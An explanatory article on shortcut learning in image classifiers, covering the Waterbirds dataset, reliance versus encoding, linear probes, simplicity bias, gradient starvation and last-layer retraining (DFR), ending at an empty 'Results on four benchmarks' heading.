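# Shortcut and core features inside the same neural network

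## What are shortcut and core features, and how do we tell which one a network uses?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to solve its training task with a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, instead of the feature that makes the answer right. Researchers built Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, to study this problem. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Each photograph has a water or land background, which matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. A program that looked only at the background would score 95% on images with the same mix of backgrounds, but it would label every gull in a forest a landbird.

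A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using adjustable weights and outputs a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. The final linear layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last list, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, a single number called the loss measures how wrong the answers are on a batch of examples, and gradient training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Standard training minimises the average loss over the whole training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average loss does not distinguish right answers based on the bird from right answers based on the background.

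The worry is older than computing. In the early 1900s, a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was watching the questioner, who tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

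In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected such cases alongside many from machine learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

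They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout well, but guessed when the shapes were moved elsewhere. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have been enough to classify the original images, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot show which one a network uses.

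### The Waterbirds images

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. They put 95% of each type on the matching background in the training set, but split each type evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets, because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable score. The counts below come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on correcting shortcuts without group labels.

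| Group | Background and bird | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | agree | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflict | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflict | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | agree | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Some papers assign the training-set sizes to the wrong groups. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four sizes in reverse order, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same reversal. Both assignments satisfy the 95% rule, but Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, state that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land.

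About 77% of the training images show landbirds, so a waterbird on land is the rarer bird in its rarer setting. A network biased towards answering "landbird" regardless of the image will also fail on this group, so a poor score there can reflect both that bias and reliance on the background.

The **core feature** is the property of the input that determines the correct label, which in Waterbirds is the bird. A **shortcut feature**, or spurious feature, is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, like the background in Waterbirds. The two features point to the same label on **agreeing inputs** and to different labels on **conflicting inputs**. Many papers, including *Just Train Twice* (2021), call the conflicting groups minority groups. The **agreement share**, *p*, is the fraction of training examples on which the two features agree, which is 0.95 for Waterbirds.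 At *p* = 1, no training example can be used to distinguish the two features.

Whether a feature is core depends on the task, not on the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues also asked networks to name the background in Waterbirds images instead of the bird. The bird then became the shortcut, and the networks did badly when it suggested the wrong background.

**Worst-group accuracy** is a network's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where it does worst. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on a ResNet-50, a common image network, that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It classified every training image correctly. On test images it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The average stays high because it weights each test group by its share of the training set, where the label and shortcut agree in 95% of images.

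Kirichenko and colleagues found a smaller gap in 2022 with the same type of network, with 98.1% accuracy on average and 74.9% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7% when they stopped standard training early. The gap is robust, but its size depends a lot on the training recipe, so no single figure represents the accuracy of standard training on Waterbirds.

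### Reliance and encoding

Reliance and encoding are easy to confuse. **Reliance** is how much a network's output depends on a feature. **Encoding** means that the feature is present in the network's activations, whether or not the output depends on it.

A made-up network with only two activations before its final layer shows how the two come apart. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *g* be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The final linear layer computes the score

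*s* = 0.5*b* + 2*g*

and the answer is "waterbird" when *s* is positive. The margin, meaning how strongly the score favours the correct label, is 2.5 on every agreeing image: 0.5 from the bird and 2 from the background. On every conflicting image it is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the answer is wrong. This network encodes the bird perfectly. It even relies on the bird a little, and yet it gets no conflicting image right. Change the weight 0.5 to zero and the answers stay exactly the same, with the bird still encoded and reliance on it now gone.

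Researchers have three main ways to look at a real network, whose activations carry no such labels.

### Accuracy on conflicting inputs

The most direct test is to show the network inputs on which the features disagree and see which one its answer matches. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small image network on a task with four shapes and four textures, where shape determined the label and texture usually matched it. The network scored 89.4% on images where texture matched the label. On images where texture and shape conflicted, it was right 5.6% of the time and gave the texture's label 87.9% of the time.

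The second of those conflict figures matters when there are more than two labels, because low accuracy on conflicting inputs is evidence of a shortcut only if the wrong answers match the shortcut's label. In another of their experiments, with ten classes of object and a texture laid over each photograph, they trained networks at *p* = 0.10, which is chance level for ten classes. Accuracy on conflicting images was 30.5%, but the networks chose the texture's label only 6.8% of the time, so most of the errors matched neither feature.

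Even a clean result shows which feature decides the prediction, but not how much the network uses the other one. The made-up network gets 0% on conflicting images whether its weight on the bird is 0.5 or zero, and it would also get 0% if its activations contained no information about the bird.

How the conflicting images are made can also favour one cue over the other. Geirhos and others (2019) blended the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time, tended to name the texture where people named the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the blending spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered far more of the image than the shape did. The blending also carried over colours and bits of outline. *On the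 Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the two cues in these images are often not equally recognisable, in which case the score may reflect which cue was easier to recognise after blending. These objections apply less to Waterbirds, since its birds and backgrounds both come from real photographs and occupy separate parts of the image.

### Accuracy with a feature shuffled or removed

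Pfungst put blinders on the horse, which removed the cue without changing the question. The equivalent for a network is to destroy one feature and measure how much accuracy drops.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the test precise in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Take a feature *S*, and in each test input replace its value with the value from another input picked at random. This keeps the distribution of *S* the same but removes its connection with the label. The network's accuracy on these altered inputs is its *S*-randomised accuracy. In a task with two equally common labels, a fall to 50% means that the network needs *S* to do better than chance. If randomising everything except *S* has no effect, the network relies on *S* alone.

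Accuracy alone is too coarse to support that second conclusion. Suppose the made-up network is given only images on which bird and background agree. Shuffling the backgrounds lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%. Shuffling the birds leaves its accuracy at 100%, as if it ignored them, but the score falls from 2.5 to 1.5 on half of the images. Shah and colleagues therefore call a network invariant to a feature only if the distribution of scores also stays essentially the same.

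The 50% floor also depends on balanced labels. On images in the Waterbirds training proportions, a rule that used only the background would still be right about 63% of the time after a shuffle, because most of the birds are landbirds and most of the backgrounds are land.

Removing the feature outright is simpler than shuffling it. When Kirichenko and colleagues put the Waterbirds birds on a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. But whatever replaces the feature can still affect the network's answer. In other experiments, they stacked a handwritten 0 or 1, as the shortcut, on top of a harder image and then blacked out the digit. They point out that a black patch may look more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the patch could still influence the answer. Shuffling avoids this problem because every replacement is a value the network has seen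 before.

Removing a feature can also remove more than the experimenter intended, and this problem is central to a current dispute over texture. Burgert and colleagues smoothed away the texture of test images and found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and scrambled the tiles, which destroys local shape, the network kept 28% of that accuracy. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

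Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that a large drop may only mean that the scrambling did more damage. They estimate the damage without using the network under test. A fixed set of hand-designed image statistics gives a ratio *J*, the spread between object categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage is the proportion of that ratio which the operation destroys:

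damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(clean images)

At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape, which points to reliance on texture. The reversal can't be attributed to calibration alone, because they also replaced tile-scrambling with a smoother distortion, and they showed it only for the operations they chose. Still, it is a reason for caution when comparing a network's reliance on two features by damaging each in a different way.

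### A linear probe on frozen activations

The first two tests concern the output. To test whether a network encodes a property, researchers freeze the network, record its activations at some layer for many inputs, and train a separate, simple classifier to predict that property from those activations alone. A classifier made of a single layer of weighted sums is called a linear probe. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations encode the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

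Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed probing as applied to language and stressed that the probe is only loosely connected to the network it examines. The two are trained separately, and the probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. Recent reviews agree: *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of whether information is available, not whether it is causally used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe on the made-up network would recover the bird type perfectly whether the output weight on it was 0.5 or zero.

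A probe's score also needs a baseline. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights, so the sensible baseline is a probe's score on an untrained network rather than chance accuracy.

The probe's own training data matter just as much, because a probe can learn the shortcut too. Park and colleagues froze a range of image representations, from raw pixels to large pretrained networks, and fitted probes to predict the object in photographs with a texture laid over them. Probes fitted at *p* = 0.10 reached 56.9% accuracy on conflicting images. Probes fitted at *p* = 1 on the same representations reached 11.4%, and gave the texture's label 85.5% of the time. Testing whether a network encodes the core feature therefore requires fitting the probe on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues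 fitted theirs on a set with equal numbers from every group, and in several cases it recovered the core feature from networks whose worst-group accuracy was 0%.

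## Why does training favour the simpler feature?

A network can encode the bird in an image and still classify the image by its background. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to find and use simple features before complex ones, or instead of them. This explanation is circular unless "simple" is defined independently of which feature the network ended up using.

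### Counting the cuts

In 2020 Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, needs one piece. In a *k*-slab feature, the two classes occupy *k* alternating bands along a line, and separating them takes *k* − 1 pieces. A 5-slab feature is therefore more complex than a linear one and simpler than a 7-slab one.

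One set of experiments used datasets in which each example consists of 50 numbers, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. In one dataset, a single number is linear and the other 49 are 5-slabs, in which the label alternates across five bands of values. In another, one number is a 5-slab and the other 49 are 7-slabs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all learned these tasks perfectly. Shuffling the simplest feature across test examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither their answers nor the distribution of their scores. The results were the same with 249 complex features and one simple one, and with different optimisers, activation functions and scales of initial weights. The networks could have learned the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the simple feature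 was removed.

The image version stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros always appear with cars, and ones always appear with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs did not change this, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. Nobody counted the cuts that separate cars from trucks, so the claim that the digit is simpler rests on intuition here. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later returned to these images, examined the networks' top ranks (the leading components of what they have learned), and found that networks do generally learn from the photographs. Shuffling can miss this because it tests only the output of the whole network.

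### When the simpler feature is less reliable

If both features are perfect, a network loses no accuracy on ordinary test data by using only one. So Shah and colleagues made the linear feature less accurate. In 10% of examples they gave it an uninformative value near zero, so it was right 95% of the time, while the 49 7-slab features stayed perfect. They tried six network sizes, with 180 combinations of training settings for each. Test accuracy reached only about 95%, and shuffling the linear feature again reduced it to chance. Training accuracy was 98% or higher, so the networks had memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of using the slabs, which would have classified them correctly.

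Two standard remedies did not help. An ensemble averages the outputs of several independently trained networks. When the linear feature was right only 75% of the time, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all had 75% accuracy, because every member relied on that feature and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs slightly altered to push it towards a wrong answer. On data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, it made networks combine several 5-slabs, but they still did not use the 7-slabs. When the alterations were too large for the 5-slabs alone to withstand, accuracy fell to 50%.

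*What shapes feature representations* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports a less absolute trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Each input in its experiments had 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16. The hard feature was the XOR of two particular bits in the other 16, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so neither bit alone gives any information about it. Across the experiments, the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's match rate varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. When the easy feature was weak, a five-layer network relied on the XOR. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on it, although the XOR was still more accurate.

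The training set had only 256 examples, so some of this preference may reflect the difficulty of learning an XOR from a small sample. That explanation does not fit the slab experiments, which used 40,000 examples or more. The effect is also not limited to artificial inputs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on images that differ mainly in texture learned from a few low-frequency components, the broad and smooth variations in an image, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

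### Features that an untrained network already exposes

An untrained network's random weights pass information about the input from layer to layer, and preserve some features better than others. Hermann and Lampinen made images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They measured how easily each feature could be read from a network using linear probes, which they fitted on images in which the features were uncorrelated. In two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When they trained the networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training.

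A match between two rankings of three features is modest evidence on its own, but the bit strings showed the same pattern. Before training, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR no better than chance.

After training, probes could read the easy feature whether or not it predicted the label, but they could read the XOR only in networks that used it. Weak probes do not explain this failure to read the XOR, because nonlinear probes trained on 2,048 examples did only slightly better. Probes could still recover individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the activations still held the information needed to compute the XOR, but the network had not combined it.

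### The first steps of training

Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer. In their setup, the first input equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for the negative class and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the positive class, and the rest are noise. At the start of training, every example pushes the weights on the first input in a consistent direction, while for the second input, the examples at +1 and those at −1 push in opposite directions and almost cancel. So after a fixed number of steps, the weights on the linear input are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs, and the test error is already close to zero. An XOR has the same problem because no single bit correlates with the label, and the initial signal weakens further for parities over more bits.

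If the simpler feature's advantage comes from the network's initial weights, different initial weights should change the outcome. Shah and colleagues tested this by taking networks that already classified perfectly using 7-slabs and training them on data that also contained a linear feature. These networks still relied partly on the slabs, but they also came to use the linear feature. Networks that started halfway between the slab solution and random weights, or closer to random, ended up using only the linear feature.

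### Gradient starvation

Once the simple feature fits the training examples, it also leaves the network less signal for learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation, describing the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

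The effect comes from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With two labels, the loss on an example with margin *m* is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^*m*)

This factor is 0.5 when the margin is zero and 0.0067 when the margin is 5. With trainable weights, the made-up Waterbirds score becomes *s* = *u*·*b* + *v*·*g*, for bird *b* and background *g*. If the network learns the background first, while *u* is still zero, and bird and background agree in every training image (*p* = 1), then the gradient on *u* is about 75 times smaller once *v* reaches 5 than it was at the start, and it keeps shrinking as *v* grows.

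At *p* = 0.95 the starvation is only partial. The background's weight stops growing at about 2.9, where the 5% of images that conflict push it down as hard as the agreeing images push it up. The pull on the bird's weight is then 0.095, about a fifth of its initial value, and half of it comes from the conflicting images.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved the general effect for two features in a linearised network, which approximates a very wide network whose weights barely change during training. If the features are slightly coupled and one is stronger, strengthening it further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

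They also tested the mechanism with a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores. This keeps margins small, so every example continues to contribute to the gradient. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 40.4% with standard training and 83.2% with the penalty, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

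Their other main test is weaker evidence for starvation. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape gives the correct label 75% of the time, and its colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset. Standard training scored 23.7% on test images where colour usually matched the wrong label, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. But colour was the more reliable feature in training, so even a statistically ideal classifier would have followed colour whenever it disagreed with shape. They also tuned the penalty on the test images, as was done for all methods on this benchmark.

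### Whether more training would fix it

Starvation slows the learning of the core feature, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that in one setting the core feature never catches up. They considered an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are independent of each other once the label is fixed. One input, the linear one, separates the classes with a single cut, and the others need more. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear input, no matter how many other inputs could also classify the data perfectly.

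Training of this kind converges to the function with the largest margin for a given amount of weight. A solution based on the linear input needs only two kinds of neuron, while a slab needs several neurons whose outputs partly cancel. The theorem also requires the gap between classes on the linear input to be large enough. For networks whose weights barely move, Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result only for a special dataset in which the linear input is at least seven times larger than the others.

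Shah and colleagues, by contrast, criticise simplicity bias for producing small margins. This does not contradict Morwani and colleagues, because Shah and colleagues measure how far an input must move before the answer changes, whereas Morwani and colleagues measure the size of the score. As Pezeshki and colleagues point out, a network can maximise its margin in the hidden layer while its decision boundary stays close to the data.

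Morwani and colleagues also looked for the bias in images without specifying the features in advance. They used a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 to convert each Waterbirds image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network on those numbers. The network's output depended almost entirely on three directions in the space of these inputs. Replacing everything else with values from another image reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%, while replacing the three directions reduced it to 62.5%, roughly chance when most birds are landbirds. A new network trained without those directions still classified well, so the rest of the input also contained useful information. This experiment does not establish whether the three directions represent the bird, the background or a mixture.

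### Availability

Counting cuts ignores the size of a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated two hidden numbers per example, set the predictivity of each, and placed them in a 100-dimensional input. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger factor, or less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

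It is rational to make some use of a shortcut that carries information, so one study measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically ideal classifier. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on a shortcut that was less accurate than the core feature. The bias grew with depth and was nearly absent in networks without nonlinear activation functions.

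Their theory covers a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common nonlinearity. It predicts that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*·*μ*, where *a* is the feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance of each class average from zero, which increases with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has *μ* ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has *μ* ≈ 0.84. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its amplification exceeds about 1.5 times the other's. The rule predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size, because the two sensitivities differ only in a ninth-order term.

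In photographs, the area a feature covers plays the role of amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it relied too much on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy. Backgrounds are likely shortcuts because they usually fill most of the picture.

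### Where measures of simplicity disagree

Linear pieces, decodability before training and time to learn give the same ranking in many experiments, but they measure different things.

The number of linear pieces a feature needs does not fully predict how readily a network learns it. When one of two linear features was amplified 64 times, nonlinear networks relied on the amplified one, although each needs a single cut and so both have the same number of linear pieces. An XOR of two bits is a 3-slab that needs only two cuts, because the sum of the bits is 0, 1 or 2 and the label changes at each step. Adding 14 irrelevant bits does not change that count, but it makes the XOR harder to find in training.

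How quickly a network learns a feature also depends on the labels. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.95 makes a network learn the background sooner, even though it doesn't change the number of cuts or the decodability before training. A network may also come to rely less on a feature it learned early. When Hermann and Lampinen made the easy feature predict the label correctly 65% of the time, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the XOR.

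Measures of availability taken during training have a similar weakness. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that one such measure rose with the correlation between shortcut and label, so it did not separate availability from predictivity. On Waterbirds, the measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned more slowly than another. The dataset's large majority of landbirds was itself a shortcut.

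Decodability before training is the most practical of the three measures for photographs, where nobody can count linear pieces, but the result depends on the architecture and the layer. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, found that the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task were partly decodable from the early layers of a trained network and much less so from the later ones. They warn against treating simple features, features in early layers and features learned early as the same thing. Newer papers use other measures. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures the bias through frequencies, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, weigh the length of a rule's description against how well the rule predicts the data.

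### The same bias helps networks generalise

A large network has enough weights to fit a training set with completely random labels, so low training loss cannot explain why networks usually do well on new examples. A leading explanation is simplicity bias. Of the many functions that fit the training data, training tends to find a simple one, and simple rules often continue to hold. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation, in which a dominant feature keeps the network from learning weaker ones, contributes to good performance on new examples. If the dominant feature still holds at test time, failing to learn the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

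The bias may not come from gradients alone. In 2019 Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so even randomly chosen weights would tend to produce one. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* cites evidence that gradient-free optimisers also favour simple solutions. This evidence fits the 2019 argument, and gradient starvation cannot explain it.

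*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that even a modest weakening of the bias towards simplicity can sharply reduce performance. Strongly biased networks have less of an advantage as the function to be learned becomes more complex, and too strong a bias can make complex functions hard to find at all. The slab experiment with the 95% feature is an extreme example of the harm from too strong a bias, because the networks lost five points of accuracy even on test data drawn from the same source as their training data.

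## Does a network that relies on a shortcut still encode the core feature?

A network that relies on a shortcut often still encodes the core feature. In 2022 Kirichenko and colleagues deleted all 240 conflicting photographs from the Waterbirds training set, which left every landbird on land and every waterbird on water (*p* = 1). A ResNet-50 trained on the remaining images scored 38.4% on the worst group of the ordinary test set. When they put the same test birds on a plain grey background, the network's worst-group accuracy rose to 94%.

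They ran the same test on networks trained at other agreement shares, and on one trained only on birds against grey.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds unrelated to bird type (*p* = 0.5) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Standard Waterbirds (*p* = 0.95) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| No conflicting images (*p* = 1) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

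Accuracy on ordinary images varied greatly with the training backgrounds, while accuracy on grey images stayed within two points. Without a background, the groups differ only in bird type, so the worst group on grey is the harder of the two types. The network trained on grey images, which had no background to rely on, beat the *p* = 1 network by only 1.5 points on grey images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared a Waterbirds network's score for a whole photograph with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The score for the photograph was close to the sum of the other two. The made-up score *s* = 0.5*b* + 2*g* is also a sum, and its background term outweighs its bird term whenever they disagree. On a grey background, the background term no longer favours either answer, so the bird term determines the answer.

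The reversed task, in which the network names the background, gave the same pattern. A network trained at *p* = 1 had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds with the bird removed.

However, all of these networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many pictures of birds. Some of the bird features may therefore predate the training on Waterbirds.

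### Digits stacked on harder pictures

To rule out that explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on Dominoes, a family of images built like the stacked digit and photograph described earlier. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and, depending on the version, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The digit on top matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

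Since a blacked-out digit can still influence the answer, they fitted a linear probe to the activations that feed each network's final layer. They used logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) and fitted it on equal numbers of images from all four groups. They call the probe's worst-group accuracy on new images the decoded accuracy.

At *p* = 1, the networks got 0% on the worst group in all three versions. At 95% and 99% agreement, the decoded accuracy almost matched that of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks.

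The decoded accuracy at *p* = 1 needs a control, because a network that has learned only to tell 0 from 1 may produce activations that happen to separate other shapes too. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks on the top digit alone and fitted the same kind of probe to them. It reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the cars and trucks. At *p* = 1, the network trained on the full images had a higher decoded accuracy than the control on the 7s and 9s, at 99%, and about the same on the clothes and vehicles. Its high decoded accuracy for clothes is therefore not evidence that training on the full images taught it anything about clothes. Below *p* = 1, the decoded accuracy was higher than the control's in every version.

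A later repeat by Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, gave lower figures. They trained networks on the car-and-truck version at *p* = 0.95 with two optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the gradient as it is, while Adam rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

| Optimiser | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, digit blacked out | Decoded |
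|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |

Judged only by its results on conflicting images and blacked-out digits, the SGD network would seem to have learned nothing about vehicles. The probe recovered much more, with 71% accuracy, but that is only about ten points above the control of Kirichenko and colleagues, which came from a somewhat different set-up. They also used SGD at *p* = 0.95 and found decoded accuracy close to the best possible. How well a network encodes the core feature therefore depends on the details of training as well as on *p*.

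On coloured digits, the two quantities diverge more gradually. In this version of the task, each of five classes contains two digits and has its own usual colour. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at each of five levels of agreement between colour and class, then refitted its last layer on digits with random colours.

| *p* | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, last layer refitted |
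|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits whose colours carried no information scored 94.5%. Between *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.95, the original networks' score fell by 44 points, while the refitted networks' score fell by only two. Encoding did get worse at the extreme. The 77.3% score at *p* = 1 has no control like the digit-only network, so part of it may reflect general-purpose activations.

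### Why this does not contradict the simplicity-bias experiments

Shah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that networks trained on stacked digits and photographs rely exclusively on the digit, a result that held for three different pairings of digit and photograph classes. But their shuffling test measured which feature the networks relied on, not whether they also encoded the photograph. The digit and photograph also always agreed in their training data, so no training example penalised a network for ignoring the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues reproduced the finding under the same condition (*p* = 1), where their own networks got 0% on the worst group.

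The two groups could still disagree about what those networks had learned. With cars and trucks at *p* = 1, the probe did no better than the control, so the network may have learned almost nothing about the photographs, although the 2026 analysis of such networks' top ranks suggests otherwise. The evidence for encoding is much stronger just below *p* = 1. Some core features are missing, such as the XOR in the Hermann and Lampinen networks that did not use it.

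### From probe to repair

If the activations already contain the core feature and the fault is in the final layer's weights, then replacing those weights should repair the network. Kirichenko and colleagues turned their probe into a method for doing this, which they called deep feature reweighting (DFR).

1. Train the whole network on the full training set with standard training. This step needs no group labels.
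2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the others. On the Waterbirds validation set this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
4. Run these examples through the frozen network and rescale each activation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.
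6. Repeat the random selection and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights to get the new final layer.

For two labels, coded as *y* = +1 or −1, step 5 chooses weights *w* and a constant *c* to minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−*y*(*w*·*z* + *c*))) + *λ* Σ |*w*ⱼ|

where *z* is the list of activations for one example and the first sum runs over the examples. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. It matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final activations, about four times as many as there are images to fit. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helps as well: on CelebA, the hair-colour task, a single fit gave 85% and an average of three gave 88.6%. The strength of the penalty, *λ*, is the only setting that needs tuning. They chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and checking on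 the other half.

The made-up network shows why balanced data moves the weight off the shortcut. Suppose the new final layer computes *u*·*b* + *v*·*g*, for bird *b* and background *g*. Half of the balanced images agree, with margin *u* + *v*, and half conflict, with margin *u* − *v*, so the average loss is

½ log(1 + e^(−(*u*+*v*))) + ½ log(1 + e^(−(*u*−*v*)))

Replacing *v* with −*v* does not change the loss. Because the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped), it is lowest at *v* = 0 for any given *u*. The fit therefore gives the background zero weight and the bird a positive weight, so every image has the same margin *u*, whether its background agrees or conflicts with the bird. If the activations contained no trace of the bird, no choice of weights could do better than chance on this data.

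### Results on four benchmarks

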